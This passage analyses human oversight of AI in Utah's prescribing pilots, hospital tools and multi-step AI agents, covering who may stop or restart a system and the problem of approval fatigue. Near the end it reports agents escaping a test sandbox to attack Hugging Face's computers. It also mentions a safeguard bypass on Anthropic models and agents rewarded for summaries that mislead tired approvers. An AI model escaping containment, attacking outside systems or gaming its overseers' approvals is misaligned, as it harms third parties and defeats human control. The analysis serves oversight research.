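The renewal figures come from *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, and the acne figures come from Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The acne agreement lasts 12 months from the day the service opens, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the state is not endorsing the company's use of AI.

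The early reviews protect patients and provide evidence about the software, but 100 patients provide only a little evidence. If physicians found no dangerous mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would make no dangerous mistakes in 100 patients about one time in 20. After 500 patients without a dangerous mistake, the upper limit would be 0.6 per cent by the same reasoning. These figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake, but doctors who review AI advice often miss some.

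Sampling has a similar limit. If the renewal system makes ten dangerous mistakes in 10,000 renewals, a random 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sets out five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. It draws an important boundary between actions a person authorises case by case and actions the software may take on its own within set limits. Both Utah pilots are designed to cross that boundary. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and want evidence from the particular setting before anyone grants it. Under their proposal, which is still untested, a system could also return to a lower level when the conditions for its safe use no longer hold.

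Critics think Utah is going too fast. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook", but acknowledges that renewing long-standing prescriptions can look like a modest step. The acne pilot has the better sequence in principle, because its middle stage lets a physician check every decision when the software begins to act alone. Moving straight from full approval to a 10 per cent sample leaves most of the first unsupervised decisions unreviewed.

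### Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) says that rules for stopping a system have to settle what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires organisations to suspend a dangerous system, but Perez notes that it does not specify who may order the suspension or when the system may restart.

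Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where someone could have stopped a system that caused informational or economic harm, such as biased risk scores, they mostly lacked clear authority to do so. With vehicles and robots, they mostly lacked the technical means. These figures exaggerate how rarely people stop AI systems, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out many cases where someone stepped in early enough to prevent harm.

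Giving everyone the power to stop a system can fail when stopping it is nobody's particular job. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station near Boston, where a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee finally pressed it, but the man died ten days later.

Needless stops are a problem too. If 100 hospital employees could each suspend the head-scan tool, and each did so by mistake once in five years, the hospital would lose the tool 20 times a year. Each time, scans would go back to the order they arrived in, and an urgent one might wait longer. The hospital could instead let any doctor disregard the tool for their own patient, and name one person on each shift who can suspend it for everybody. That person should be able to act on a credible report before anyone has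 proved what is wrong.

Often it is enough to stop part of a system. In the Royal College of Radiologists' case of the child with a bleed, the department kept using the tool for adults and moved all children's head scans to the top of the list. Someone had to know both that the tool worked for adults and that it had never been meant for children to choose that remedy.

Restarting calls for more evidence than stopping, because there is usually time to collect it. The breast-screening tool went back to normal once it had a new threshold for the updated equipment, and its recall rate was acceptable again without a loss of sensitivity for cancer. Perez describes a much larger case from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by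 nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method.

The specialist who repaired a system is a poor choice as the only person to approve its return to use, since people easily overlook flaws in their own repairs. Before Duke released a new version of Sepsis Watch's display in January 2019, both the frontline nurses and the governance committee reviewed and approved it. The nurses knew whether it would work during a shift, and the committee could consider the effects on other departments.

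### What happens to a concern

Dividing oversight works only if a concern reaches somebody who can act on it. The nurses at Duke could comment through a short survey on their tablet, by email or at regular meetings, and some comments led to changes. At first, for example, the rapid response nurse passed treatment reminders to the nurse who managed new arrivals, and that nurse was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that calling the bedside nurse directly worked better, so they removed the extra step.

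Several emergency doctors asked to hear about cases of sepsis that they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. The project team had also noticed that hospital managers responded to statistics, while frontline clinicians cared more about individual patients. The team began developing reports on single patients for the doctors and nurses who had treated them.

If an emergency doctor reports that the head-scan tool missed a bleed, it helps the doctor to hear whether the scan was blurred, whether others had reported similar misses and whether the hospital will change anything. A monthly accuracy figure is much less useful. Even hearing that the error was probably isolated is useful if someone explains why. A doctor who never gets an answer may stop reporting, and some doctors already hesitate to put a disagreement with an AI system in writing because of the legal risk.

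Formal groups of experts can have the same difficulty. In 2026 a medical board wrote to Utah's Department of Commerce, urging it to suspend the prescription renewals immediately, pending further discussion. In its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the department pointed out that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill.

That answer was fair about the immediate danger to patients but weaker on the later phases, when a physician would review only a sample. The board had the medical knowledge but could only recommend a stop, since only the agency that had approved the pilot could order one. Agreeing beforehand on which findings would pause the pilot and who would judge them could prevent some of this friction.

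### AI agents that act in many steps

All four designs become harder to run when the AI system is an agent. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and the user often has to approve steps along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user is then both an operator who wants the task finished and an overseer who is supposed to interrupt it. After many requests, people start approving them without paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

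Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Without oversight, it will complete the whole task without an error about 61 per cent of the time. A user who catches half of the wrong steps raises this to 78 per cent. But if the user also objects to 2 per cent of the correct steps, there will be about one needless interruption in every task and only one real catch in every four tasks, so the user may start clicking "approve" without checking. A tired user who catches only one wrong step in ten brings the success rate back down to 64 per cent.

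According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking users to confirm actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

Operator-led oversight therefore gets weaker as the number of steps grows, unless something reduces the number of decisions operators must make. Specialists can help before the agent starts by limiting which files it may open or how much money it may spend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, along with automatic checks for anything that does not need human judgement. But agents are meant to handle situations that nobody has spelled out, so specialists can't foresee every harmful sequence of permitted steps.

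Domain experts can concentrate on the plan and on the few steps that would be hard to undo. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that software developers already do some of this by setting up an agent to avoid mistakes they expect and revising its plan with it before it begins. But a good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

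Reviewing work in batches also saves attention. The agent finishes a meaningful part of the task, and the user then reviews all the changes together, which makes it easier to see whether they fit. This works well for a draft or code that the user can still reject, but it is no use for a payment that has already gone out, so steps like that still need approval beforehand. Amazon's system for building agents offers two kinds of checkpoint, one where the user only confirms an action and one where the user takes over and can change the details.

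Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations support the overseer by rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits if the output goes through. An organisation could also plant known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them needs a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Recording how long someone takes over each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff who know they are being timed may simply wait a few seconds before clicking.

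One objection to their argument is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but doubt that any display can keep a person alert through hundreds of approvals.

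Their reply about adaptation is reasonable, but it is too early to be sure it is right. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers describing their own experience, and they call for more research on how long-term use of agents affects people. They propose measures from several fields, and nobody has yet shown how well those measures work together for agents.

Approval fatigue can mislead specialists as well. If a company treats each approval as a sign that the agent did well, it will count a tired user's clicks as successes. Training the agent on those approvals may then reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. To judge how good the agent is, a data scientist needs an independent check of what it did, just as a hospital needs more than a low number of overrides to show that a tool is accurate.

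Agents may also act across several organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that this may happen unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails. In July 2026, about 700 agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents.
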